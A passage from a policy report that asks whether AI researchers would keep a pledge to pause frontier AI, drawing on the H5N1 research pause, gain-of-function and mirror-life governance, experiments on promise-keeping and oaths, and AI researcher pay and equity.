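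The pause ended in a less reassuring way. It was meant to allow time for discussion and for governments to review their policies, and Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in their closing letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, that these aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not finished its rules. Asked about this in *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier told Greenfieldboyce that the rules might take up to three more years and added, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" Resuming did not breach the pledge, because nobody had promised to wait for every government. But the people who wanted to resume the work also decided whether the conditions for resuming had been met. An AI pledge that lasts "until it is safe" would have the same weakness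 unless somebody else made that decision.

### Grants as a reason to keep the pledge

The researchers could gain grants and scientific credit from these experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a rise of a third in the NIH's influenza funding, from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007. But that money was for the whole field, and scientists spend their grants on staff and equipment. A few months' lead in follow-up experiments would have been worth little to anyone personally.

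The grants also gave researchers a reason to comply. The US government had funded both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes, and was now uneasy about them. A virologist who ignored the pause would have risked offending the field's main funder. In the decision rule, the grants raised the penalty, L, at least as much as the gain, W. AI companies are in the opposite position, because their investors are paying for the work that a pledge would stop.

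The funder's control over researchers became clearer after the pledge ended. AFP's *Scientists lift freeze on controversial flu research* (2013) reported that work would resume in countries whose governments had approved it, but not in the United States or in US-funded projects elsewhere. Kawaoka had just helped declare the pause over, but he still could not restart his experiments.

### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

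In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an altered virus, but they undermined the claim that good laboratories could contain one. On 17 October the White House stopped funding research that it expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. People often call such experiments gain-of-function research. By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had joined the group Scientists for Science, which argued that researchers could do this work safely.

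Their agreement was no longer necessary. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause covered every federal agency, so researchers could not take a blocked project to another one. Agency heads, Epstein adds, could grant exceptions only for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. The restriction also reached beyond American laboratories. *Influenza A viruses are transmitted via the air* reports that experimenters at Fouchier's institution, working under Dutch permits, handled a transmissible H5N1 virus in line with the American conditions.

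The review system that replaced the pause also had gaps. By 2024 the health department had reviewed only four proposals under the new rules. It approved two with changes, paid for only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either they misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. None of these rules covered privately funded research.

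President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025, the day before a new version of the old system was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His officials missed their 120-day deadline by most of a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids all federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder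 to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The rules remain weakest for privately funded research. Institutions that take federal funds must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the government only "strongly encouraged" those that take none to adopt similar procedures. Genentech was outside the gene-splicing guidelines in 1976 because it too was privately funded. Withholding government grants would do even less to halt frontier AI, because companies pay for nearly all of it.

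### What mirror life is and why scientists fear it

A footnote to the 2026 policy adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the forbidden research. Nobody has made a mirror organism yet. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

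In December 2024, 38 scientists explained the danger in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that help set off an antibody response. Ordinary bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually kills them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply until they killed the person, and they might do the same in many animals and plants.

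Mirror bacteria could also spread outdoors. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use some common foods, but *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could too. Scientists might engineer a strain to depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but somebody else could later remove that safeguard. Drugs and resistant crops would protect only some people and places.

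The 38 call their analysis uncertain, and most of them had been sceptical at first. British government advisers said that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect cells, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. Adamala and colleagues thought scientists would need at least a decade and large investments to be able to make mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

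### A recommendation that people call a moratorium

Some of the 38 had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up before the paper appeared. She had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect any invader, until immunologists told her otherwise. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had brought her and others working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists (Zimmer, 2024). *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 magazine article, reports that many researchers involved in a 2019 meeting on the subject at the US National Science Foundation had reversed course by 2024. Like Janet Mertz in 1971, these scientists dropped a project that might have made them famous, though no rule required them to.

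But the paper contains no pledge. Its authors wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created", recommended that nobody permit research with that goal, and asked funders to say they would not support it. They promised only to organise further discussions in 2025, although several of them had already stopped such research. There seems to be no published list of researchers who have since promised to abstain.

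No formal international moratorium exists either, though some descriptions could suggest one. Evans et al. (2025) describe the paper as a call by scientists for a ban in their own field, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Mirror life* says leading scientists have called for "a pause or moratorium". Supporters of an AI pledge, including a conditional one proposed in 2026, have used mirror life as a model. They can fairly cite it as a case of scientists renouncing a goal, but not as a moratorium that scientists have kept.

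Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 continued the discussion, and another followed in Singapore in September 2026. KZ24 also reports a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board that mirror cells might spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. Neither the meetings nor the warning placed binding limits on anyone. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspected others of doing so. Another RAND paper in August 2026, summarised in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), still found no concerted effort to govern the research. The strictest measure so far is the footnote in the American policy, which applies only to federal funding.

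### What mirror life would pay

Mirror bacteria have few obvious uses. They might manufacture mirror-image molecules or serve as living medicines, but Adamala and colleagues say there are other ways to do both. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage.

A long wait reduces the payoff further. Suppose mirror bacteria had a 5% chance of leading to a product worth $1 billion in 20 years (these numbers are invented). An investor who wanted a 10% annual return would value that chance today at 0.05 × $1 billion ÷ 1.1^20, or about $7.4 million, before subtracting the cost of the research. If a permitted method could make the same product for less, the investor would gain nothing from the forbidden one.

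Scientists who renounced mirror life gave up the chance to be first, as well as real grants, since Chinese and German public funders had supported large projects in mirror biology. But much of their expertise transfers to building ordinary synthetic cells, which the 2024 paper encourages. They also saw the danger as extreme. With W low and the moral cost, m, very high, the decision rule predicts that they would stop. Their choice is therefore poor evidence about what people would do if equally dangerous work came with a large salary.

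### The exemption for mirror-image molecules

One part of mirror biology, mirror-image drugs, could make money. The body's enzymes break down ordinary protein drugs quickly but have trouble with mirror-image versions, which could stay active longer and provoke a weaker immune reaction. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on making such molecules for research or medicine. One of those colleagues, Hiroaki Suga, co-founded PeptiDream, a Japanese company that develops drugs from peptides (short chains of amino acids).

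The exemption makes scientific sense because a molecule can't reproduce. It doesn't cover every step towards a cell. The authors would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring sales of the components of mirror DNA. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in cells that assembles proteins. It could make mirror drugs far more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

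A RAND scientist replying in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* thinks the boundary should be much wider. He argues that malicious groups will be unable to make mirror organisms only if legitimate laboratories stop well short of making them, which may mean sacrificing useful applications. So far nobody has asked drug developers to accept such a boundary, which would require them to give up something they could sell.

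### Do pledges leave profitable work alone?

Most of the pledges since 1957 have a similar exemption. The Göttingen physicists refused to work on weapons but kept nuclear energy, the 1974 letter warned about the experiments that led to insulin but did not ask scientists to stop them, and the societies that renounced cloned babies kept cloned embryos for research. One explanation is that scientists draw the line where they give up the least. They know the field and write the terms, and colleagues are more likely to sign if the pledge allows their own work.

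A more charitable explanation is that useful work is worth some risk and useless work isn't, so a careful person would also start by forbidding dangerous experiments with few benefits. The mirror life paper fits this explanation well. We could tell the two explanations apart only if a pledge covered work that was both the most dangerous and the most profitable, and none of these pledges did. The H5N1 pledge comes closest, since its signers gave up the experiments they most wanted to do, but those experiments brought them credit rather than money, and they stopped for only a year.

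Self-interest may have shaped the record even if every signer was sincere. Suppose scientists consider ten pledges, five that require little sacrifice and five that require a lot, and sign only the first five. Historians will find five pledges, all kept, and may conclude that scientists are very reliable. Nobody will have broken the other five, because nobody signed them. AI researchers might likewise refuse to sign a pledge rather than sign it and break it.

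An exemption like the one for mirror molecules would also be harder to write for AI, because a halt would forbid the companies' most valuable product, a more capable general model. The companies could still sell access to existing models and build specialised tools, which might bring in a lot of money for a few years. A pledge with that exemption would cost them much less than closing down, but far more than any group of scientists has yet agreed to give up.

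## Experiments on keeping promises when breaking them pays

Few of the scientists who made the pledges described so far could have earned much by breaking them, so those pledges are a weak test of the claim that people break promises when the gain is large enough. Economists and psychologists can test it more directly because they set the gain themselves. They let people make a promise, offer them money to break it and count how many do. The sums are usually a few dollars, but a British television show let contestants who had just made a promise choose whether to break it for thousands of pounds.

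### What a promise adds in the laboratory

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each pair, player A decides whether to trust player B. If A declines, both get $5. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it lands on one. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or the die landed on one. Taking the $14 earns B an extra $4, costs A $10 on average, and carries no risk of punishment.

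When nobody could send notes, 44% of the B players chose to roll. When each B could first write A a note, 67% chose to roll. In a second version, which paid both players $7 if A declined, notes from B raised the share from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference, so contact between the players was not enough to raise the share.

Many of the notes contained a promise to roll. Of the 48 B players who promised, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. Part of that gap probably arose because people who already meant to cooperate were more willing to promise. The comparison between sessions with and without notes is more reliable, since the experimenters decided who could write. B players rolled 22 to 24 percentage points more often in the sessions where they could write.

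Even so, 10 of the 48 promisers broke their word for $4. The expected penalty was zero, so the decision rule implies that the moral cost of a breach, m, was less than $4 for about a fifth of them.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, designed to remove players' concern about what an outsider would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so concern about how they looked to the experimenters does not explain why players kept their promises.

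The form of the promise seems to matter more. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing. Behaviour was much the same as when players could send no messages. Scientists who sign a research pledge usually sign somebody else's wording, which may bind them less than a promise they wrote themselves. But a public signature, unlike an anonymous slip of paper, puts the signer's reputation at risk.

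### Guilt or the promise itself

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt at disappointing other people. Suppose B thinks that A put the chance of B rolling at τ. On average A then expected to receive 10τ dollars, and a selfish B disappoints A by that amount. If each dollar of disappointment costs B an amount of guilt worth γ dollars, B prefers to roll when

10 > 14 − 10γτ, or γτ > 0.4.

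Someone with a γ of 0.5 rolls only if they think A was more than 80% confident in them. On this theory, a promise works by raising A's confidence, and B cooperates because B knows this. The data fit this theory. In the first version with notes from B, those who rolled guessed that A players had put the chance of a roll at 73% on average, while those who didn't roll guessed 45%.

If the guilt theory is right, scepticism about an AI pledge could be partly self-fulfilling. A researcher who signs a pledge that everybody expects to fail will disappoint few people by breaking it, and so will feel little guilt.

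People may instead dislike breaking their word regardless of what anyone expects. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested the two explanations against each other in a similar game with 192 students in Jena, Germany, using the same payoffs in euros. Pairs exchanged short computer messages, and most players promised to roll if chosen to decide. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A new partner who had received a promise from somebody else therefore expected about as much as the original partner would have. If people kept promises only to avoid guilt at disappointing others, switching to such a partner should have made no difference.

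In Vanberg's experiment, deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they faced the person they had promised, but 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received a promise from another player. The second rate was almost the same as the 52% among deciders who kept their partner but had promised nothing. Promisers' guesses about what their partner expected barely differed between the two situations, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping promises as such. The gap comes from only six independent sessions, though it went the same way in all of them. Deciders who thought their partner expected more were still more likely to roll, so guilt may also play a part.

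The deciders' promises affected only how they treated the person they had promised. Scientists usually make a research pledge to the public or to their profession, and nobody in particular can say a signer has let them down. A pledge among colleagues who know each other is closer to what the students in Jena faced.

### Larger prizes on television

The British television show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, tempted players with much more than four dollars. Two finalists talked briefly, and then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150. About half of the jackpots were worth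 more than three months of median British earnings.

Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The figure was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% as the prize grew, with no statistically significant further fall above roughly £1,500. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012), a separate analysis of the same show, also found less cooperation for larger prizes.

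These results support the claim that money weakens cooperation, but not the stronger claim that everyone stops cooperating once the prize is large. Compared with splitting, stealing gains a contestant half the jackpot if the opponent splits and nothing if the opponent steals. With a £20,000 jackpot and a 45% chance that the opponent splits, stealing gains £4,500 on average (0.45 × £10,000). Nearly half of the finalists turned down gambles like this one. Some were less generous than they look, because a contestant who was sure the opponent would steal could split without losing money and appear decent on television.

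Earlier work gives even less support to the idea that larger sums change behaviour. Van den Assem and colleagues note that most experiments found no effect of stake size on cooperation and similar choices, even when the stakes were worth several months' wages. Studies of an American show with an average prize of about $3,500 also found almost no effect. On a Dutch show, contestants cooperated slightly more when the prize was larger.

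People may judge a prize by comparing it with what else they could have won. In the show's early episodes, doubling the highest jackpot a pair could have won made contestants over 12 percentage points more likely to split the one they got. Several hundred pounds looked trivial to people who had just missed a chance at tens of thousands. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew what to expect. If researchers judge money in the same way, an offer that would persuade someone on a university salary to break a pledge might not persuade someone whose colleagues earn ten times as much.

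About half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and a promise was the best single predictor of the choice. Van den Assem and colleagues estimate that, for a typical contestant, promisers were 31 percentage points more likely to split. If that gap held across the whole sample, about 67% of promisers and 36% of the others split, so roughly one promiser in three stole. The researchers do not claim that promising caused anyone to split, since honest people may have been more willing to promise. After accounting for promises, they still found less splitting when jackpots were larger, but they report no test of whether promises became less reliable as the jackpot grew, which is the result that would bear most directly on an AI pledge.

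The paper also cites a finding that promises on the Dutch show predicted cooperation when contestants volunteered them, but not when the host had asked for them. A scientist who signs a pledge because a campaign or an employer asked may be more like the contestants who were prompted.

Contestants were no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to, and may have been slightly less likely. This is a bad sign for conditional pledges, which depend on people keeping their word because others have given theirs. Contestants had a selfish reason to steal when they expected their opponent to split, since stealing pays only in that case. A company whose rivals have all stopped AI research has a similar incentive to break its pledge.

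Lying was also part of the entertainment. In the first round, 41% of the eventual finalists lied about the prize money they held, and their final opponents did not punish them for it. Scientists would probably feel worse about breaking a pledge to their profession than contestants felt about lying in a game.

### People with a price and people without one

Average rates of cooperation can hide large differences between groups. On *Golden Balls*, 20-year-old men were about 22 percentage points less likely to split than women of the same age. Men became more cooperative with age, and from 46 onwards they were significantly more likely to split than women.

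*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports a clearer division between participants. Japanese participants played single-round cooperation games for small sums, around 1,000 yen, without making promises. The researchers compared their choices in one game with their choices in others at low, medium and high stakes. Of the 151 people who had not cooperated at all in the first game, 71.5% cooperated at low stakes, 49% at medium and 24.5% at high. Among the 40 who had cooperated fully, the figures were 90%, 90% and 82.5%.

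Most of the first group seem to have been willing to break a promise for a small sum. The second group hardly responded to the stakes, but the stakes were all small, and a large sum might have moved them too. Participants also faced all three levels together, which may have encouraged some of them to be generous only when it cost them little. If AI researchers are divided similarly, the people who matter most to a pledge are those who would break it for a modest raise, and a survey of the profession's average opinion would not show how many there are.

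### Do oaths make people more honest?

Experiments on oaths come closer to random tests of a pledge, because the experimenter can decide who swears one. The largest, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which evading tax left them with more money. It compared 21 oaths, which 44 experts had helped to propose and select, with no oath. Ten oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear benefit.

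A good wording is also hard to identify in advance. According to the Prague University of Economics and Business's *Management summary* of the study, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better. The drafters of a research pledge would probably have to guess which wording to use, because they can't test 21 versions on a whole profession.

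*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combines several studies and reports a smaller effect than earlier reviews had. It estimates that an oath cut the odds of dishonest behaviour by about 21%, so if half of a group would otherwise have cheated, about 44% would cheat after taking the oath. In one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty, perhaps because participants resented having to take it. The paper also notes that earlier work, especially outside the laboratory, had found no evidence that oaths were effective. It found that a commitment to another individual had no effect on dishonesty. This seems to conflict with the Jena results, in which a promise changed students' behaviour only towards the person who had received it. But the Jena students were deciding whether to share money, not whether to cheat, so both findings may be right.

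Future managers responded more strongly in a smaller experiment. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that offering them a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%. The evidence for that overall fall is weak (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test), but the share of people who were honest throughout more than tripled. The oath reduced selfish lies, which benefited the liar at the other player's expense, much more than lies that benefited both players. An AI researcher who believes that a more capable model will help everyone would see breaking the pledge as similar to the second kind of lie, so an oath may do little to restrain them.

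Effects of this size can be useful to a tax office, because an oath that makes thousands of taxpayers slightly more honest easily brings in more revenue than it costs. BPS Research Digest quotes Zickfeld and colleagues calling honesty oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions". A research pledge that one breach can defeat needs nearly everyone to comply, so an improvement of eight points would not be enough. If a breach requires hundreds of staff, as building a frontier AI model does, a modest effect could still make it harder for a company to recruit them.

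Professional oaths can also carry penalties, unlike a few sentences on a screen. All bank employees in the Netherlands have had to swear an oath since 2015, and a disciplinary body can punish them for breaking its rules. If such an oath improves behaviour, fear of punishment may be part of the reason. A voluntary research pledge would have no disciplinary body unless its organisers created one.

### From a game to a research pledge

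No experiment described here combines a very large reward with random assignment of promises. The experimenters who controlled who could promise or swear used small sums, while the *Golden Balls* contestants played for large sums but chose for themselves whether to promise. None of the stakes came close to the multimillion-dollar gains at issue in the argument about AI. Even if cooperation levels off at around 45% between £1,500 and £100,000, we can't tell from these data whether it would stay there or collapse at £10 million.

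Laboratory rates of promise-breaking also can't be applied directly to scientists. In the Santa Barbara experiment, 79% of promisers kept their word. In 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in their research. If each had independently had the same chance of keeping their word, the chance that all of them would do so was roughly 1 in 9,000. Yet as far as anyone knows, all 39 kept it, probably because scientists depend on colleagues, funders and journals in a way that anonymous players don't.

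A pledge gets harder to keep over time, which the experiments don't capture. Players act on a promise within minutes, before anything has changed. Over two years, a researcher may receive several offers, see co-signers leave the field, and read new evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Each is a new occasion to reconsider the pledge, and some may be good reasons to abandon it. The experiments also concern individuals, whereas a company's decision to break a pledge would involve a board, lawyers and investors, each of whom could feel that someone else was responsible.

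Signers can also reinterpret a pledge instead of breaking it. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examines what contestants said before a similar choice on a high-stakes television show. The researchers expected people who planned to steal to avoid outright lies and prefer statements they could later defend as true. For example, "I want us to split" expresses a wish without committing the speaker to anything. They classified statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. Contestants who used implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate.

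People who already planned to steal may have chosen the vaguer words, so the wording did not necessarily cause the stealing. Either way, vague wording is a reason to trust a pledge less. A condition is less worrying if outsiders can check whether it has been met, but they could not do this for the flu researchers' pause.

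## What AI researchers are paid, and what happens when some refuse, 2012 to 2026

The largest jackpot in the *Golden Balls* study was £100,150. A well-paid researcher at a leading AI company can now earn more than that in a month, mostly in shares. Until about 2012, most AI researchers worked at universities for ordinary academic salaries.

### From universities to companies

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs much better than earlier programs. They formed a company with no products and auctioned it that December. Google won with a bid of $44 million, in effect paying that sum to hire the three of them.

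Other companies soon recruited the same way. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America took company jobs in 2011, roughly as many as took university jobs. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities. Companies attracted researchers with their data and computers as well as with pay.

Reliable figures for those years are scarce. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it had to publish what it paid its best-paid staff. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, spent about $345,000 per employee that year, including non-researchers.

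### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that only a few senior people had received such offers. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the three had received $100 million to sign.

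Journalists, mostly citing unnamed sources, reported several larger packages. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta doubled it. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch declined but joined Meta in October on terms neither side has published.

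The reported totals, even if accurate, cover several years of pay, mostly in shares, and may depend on the share price or on targets the researcher has to meet. They also describe perhaps a few dozen people, so an argument about whether AI researchers in general would keep a pledge shouldn't rest on what Meta offered Tulloch.

Many people refused to join Meta. Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines and that none had accepted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said some of his employees would not even talk to Meta, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

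These refusals show that researchers care about where they work and with whom, but those who refused went on building AI for Meta's competitors. Some also made a lot of money by staying. The pay figures in Anthropic's stock market filing imply that the company valued the stock units it awarded in June 2025 at about $5.39 a share. Investors paid $83 a share at the listing 17 months later, about 15 times as much. If an employee had stayed and received $5 million of those units, they would have been worth about $77 million at the listing, assuming all of them had vested.

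### Shares at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI and Anthropic, too, most pay comes in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, which used figures OpenAI had given investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

Better figures exist for Anthropic, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the sale raised about $81 billion, the largest listing on record. The banks that ran the sale then used their right to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Employees did not receive that money, nearly all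 of which went to the company, but they gained because the sale put a public price on the shares Anthropic had awarded them. Some of the proceeds may still reach researchers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists hiring and retaining employees among the company's stated uses for the money.

News reports valued Anthropic employees' equity at an average of $44 million each. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* explains the calculation. At the end of September, staff held options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has met certain conditions. At $83 a share, the total is $232.5 billion, divided among about 5,300 employees. Subtracting what employees would have to pay to use their options lowers the average to about $43 million.

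That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because people who joined early have far more than recent recruits. Anthropic had only 940 employees at the end of 2024. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports estimates from Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million, 2,800 have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. If these estimates are right, the median employee has more than $10 million.

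But the estimates come from a model. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, says the windfall reaches former as well as current employees, so some of the 600 may have left. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, cites a CNBC figure of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Before the listing, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* pointed out that the filing has too little detail about individual holdings to settle the number.

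Much of this wealth was also hard to foresee, since Anthropic made only about $41 million in sales in 2023. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average, once all of it vests. For someone who joins today to see the same growth, the company would have to be worth about $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy.

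Anthropic thought it was promising something closer to an ordinary, if very generous, pay package. In June 2026 it still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for restricted stock units, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Accountants generally value such awards at the share price on the day the company grants them. Divided among 5,300 people, the expense is about $4.5 million each, most of which they would earn over the next few years.

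### What it costs to leave

Companies award shares partly to stop employees leaving. Employees earn the shares in instalments, a process called vesting, and usually lose any unvested shares when they resign. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest over four years of service. Options can follow a similar schedule. A quarter of the award that Anthropic's finance chief received in 2024 vested after one year, and the rest was to vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

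Suppose a researcher received an award on that schedule exactly two years before the listing, and the full award is worth $66 million, Weinberg's average. By the listing, half has vested, and the researcher keeps that $33 million even if they leave. The other $33 million vests at about $1.4 million a month until November 2028. If the researcher resigned on the day of the listing, they would lose that unvested $33 million, before tax and at the offer price. By comparison, the invented researcher in this report's first example stood to gain $2 million by breaking a pledge.

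Across the whole company, unvested awards were probably worth more than vested ones. None of the restricted stock units had met their service condition by 19 November, and about 49% of the options' value was unvested in June. If that percentage held in November, about $155 billion of the staff's $227 billion was unvested, or $29 million per employee. Andrew Benson of Hill.com told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving.

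OpenAI reportedly reduced one part of this penalty in December 2025, when it dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months for any shares to vest. A new employee who has second thoughts and quits after three months now loses less.

Shares that have already vested, by contrast, make it easier to leave. A person with $33 million can afford to resign on principle, which few academics can. Before the listing, staff could sell shares only when the company arranged it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for $4.66 billion of shares. Since the listing, eligible employees other than the founders have been able to sell 10% of their holdings, and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. The listing may therefore lead more people to leave in 2027, some for reasons of conscience and many to retire.

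A halt by the whole company would also threaten vested shares. A researcher who resigns alone keeps their shares in a growing business, but one who persuades the company to stop may wipe out most of their own savings and their colleagues'. Employees therefore have a stronger financial reason to oppose a company pledge than to avoid resigning on their own.

Employees who plan to give their money away still have a financial reason to stay. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before 17 May 2024 can donate up to half of their vested shares, and the company will contribute three times as much. An employee who wants to fund malaria nets may think that resigning would take money from the people who need them.

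### Evidence that money is not the only motive

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. He compared the job offers that each biologist in a group received at the end of postdoctoral training. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would be misleading, because the most able scientists may get both better pay and more freedom. Employers that let scientists publish tended to offer the same person roughly a quarter less than employers that did not.

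This is good evidence that many scientists will give up some money, though a later survey of PhD students by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that they differ widely in how much they would give up to publish. But a quarter of a biologist's starting salary is tens of thousands of dollars a year at most, and the study doesn't show that the same people would give up $33 million. Stern's biologists were also giving up money to do more science. Under a halt to AI research, people would have to accept less money and less science, so the preference Stern measured might make them less willing to keep a pledge.

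Like Stern's biologists, some AI researchers have accepted less money to do research they preferred. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, said that when he joined in 2015 he turned down offers of two or three times what he thought he was worth. He wanted to work at OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave stronger evidence of conscience in 2024. He left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, then refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which threatened to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who didn't sign. He believed that refusing would cost about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists exposed it, so he probably lost much less than he expected, but he could not have known that when he refused. A more recent example is Jacob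 Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested.

In the decision rule, people like Kokotajlo have a moral cost, m, of millions of dollars. There are few such people, and those who stayed may have thought the danger was small rather than that the money was worth it. Kokotajlo and Coxon also acted without a pledge, and might have found it easier if colleagues had promised to do the same.

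### How companies replace people who refuse

Whether a refusal slows the work depends on how easily companies can hire someone else. Suppose a share f of researchers withdraws from frontier AI. Companies compete for those who remain, so pay rises. Higher pay attracts more people and also leads companies to make do with fewer. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of labour grows when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which companies cut their hiring. Pay stops rising when the two effects together have closed the gap f, which gives

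rise in pay ≈ f / (s + d)

fall in work ≈ f × d / (s + d).

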